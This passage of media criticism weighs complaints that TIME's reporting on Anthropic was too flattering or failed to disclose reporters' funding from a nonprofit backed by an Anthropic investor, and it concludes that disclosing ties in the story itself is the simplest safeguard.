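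The complaint about tone has some merit. Breaker quoted Booth and Perrigo describing Anthropic's revenues as "a rocket ship" and its products as good enough to shock stock markets. It is harder to fault them for quoting a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the government's hostility partly to the company's failure to donate to Trump. The memo was newsworthy and did not flatter Amodei. TIME also published the Pentagon negotiator's side at length the same day.

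Tarbell's funding drew further criticism on August 4, when Briceno (2026) wrote for Fox News, in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, that TIME and The Verge were not telling readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor funded their AI reporters. This claim is too sweeping about TIME, which did disclose Tarbell's support on Pillay's author page. But readers can easily miss an author page, and a line in the article itself, like the one NBC added, would answer the objection better.

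The conservative site Townhall made a similar charge six weeks later. In *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, Bolt (2026) accused the magazine of hiding funding ties behind an alarmist cover. Bolt presumably meant "The AI Tipping Point", which TIME credits to Perrigo and which came out the day before Bolt's article. The listed subjects of Bolt's article include Tarbell's backer Dustin Moskovitz.

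The critics disagree about which way TIME leans. Breaker criticized the magazine as too kind to an AI company, while Bolt criticized it as too receptive to people who want to restrain the industry. A reporter could make both mistakes, since Anthropic builds frontier models and also warns about them. The simplest protection for Booth, who will soon cover the company from its home city, is to disclose any relevant tie in the story itself.
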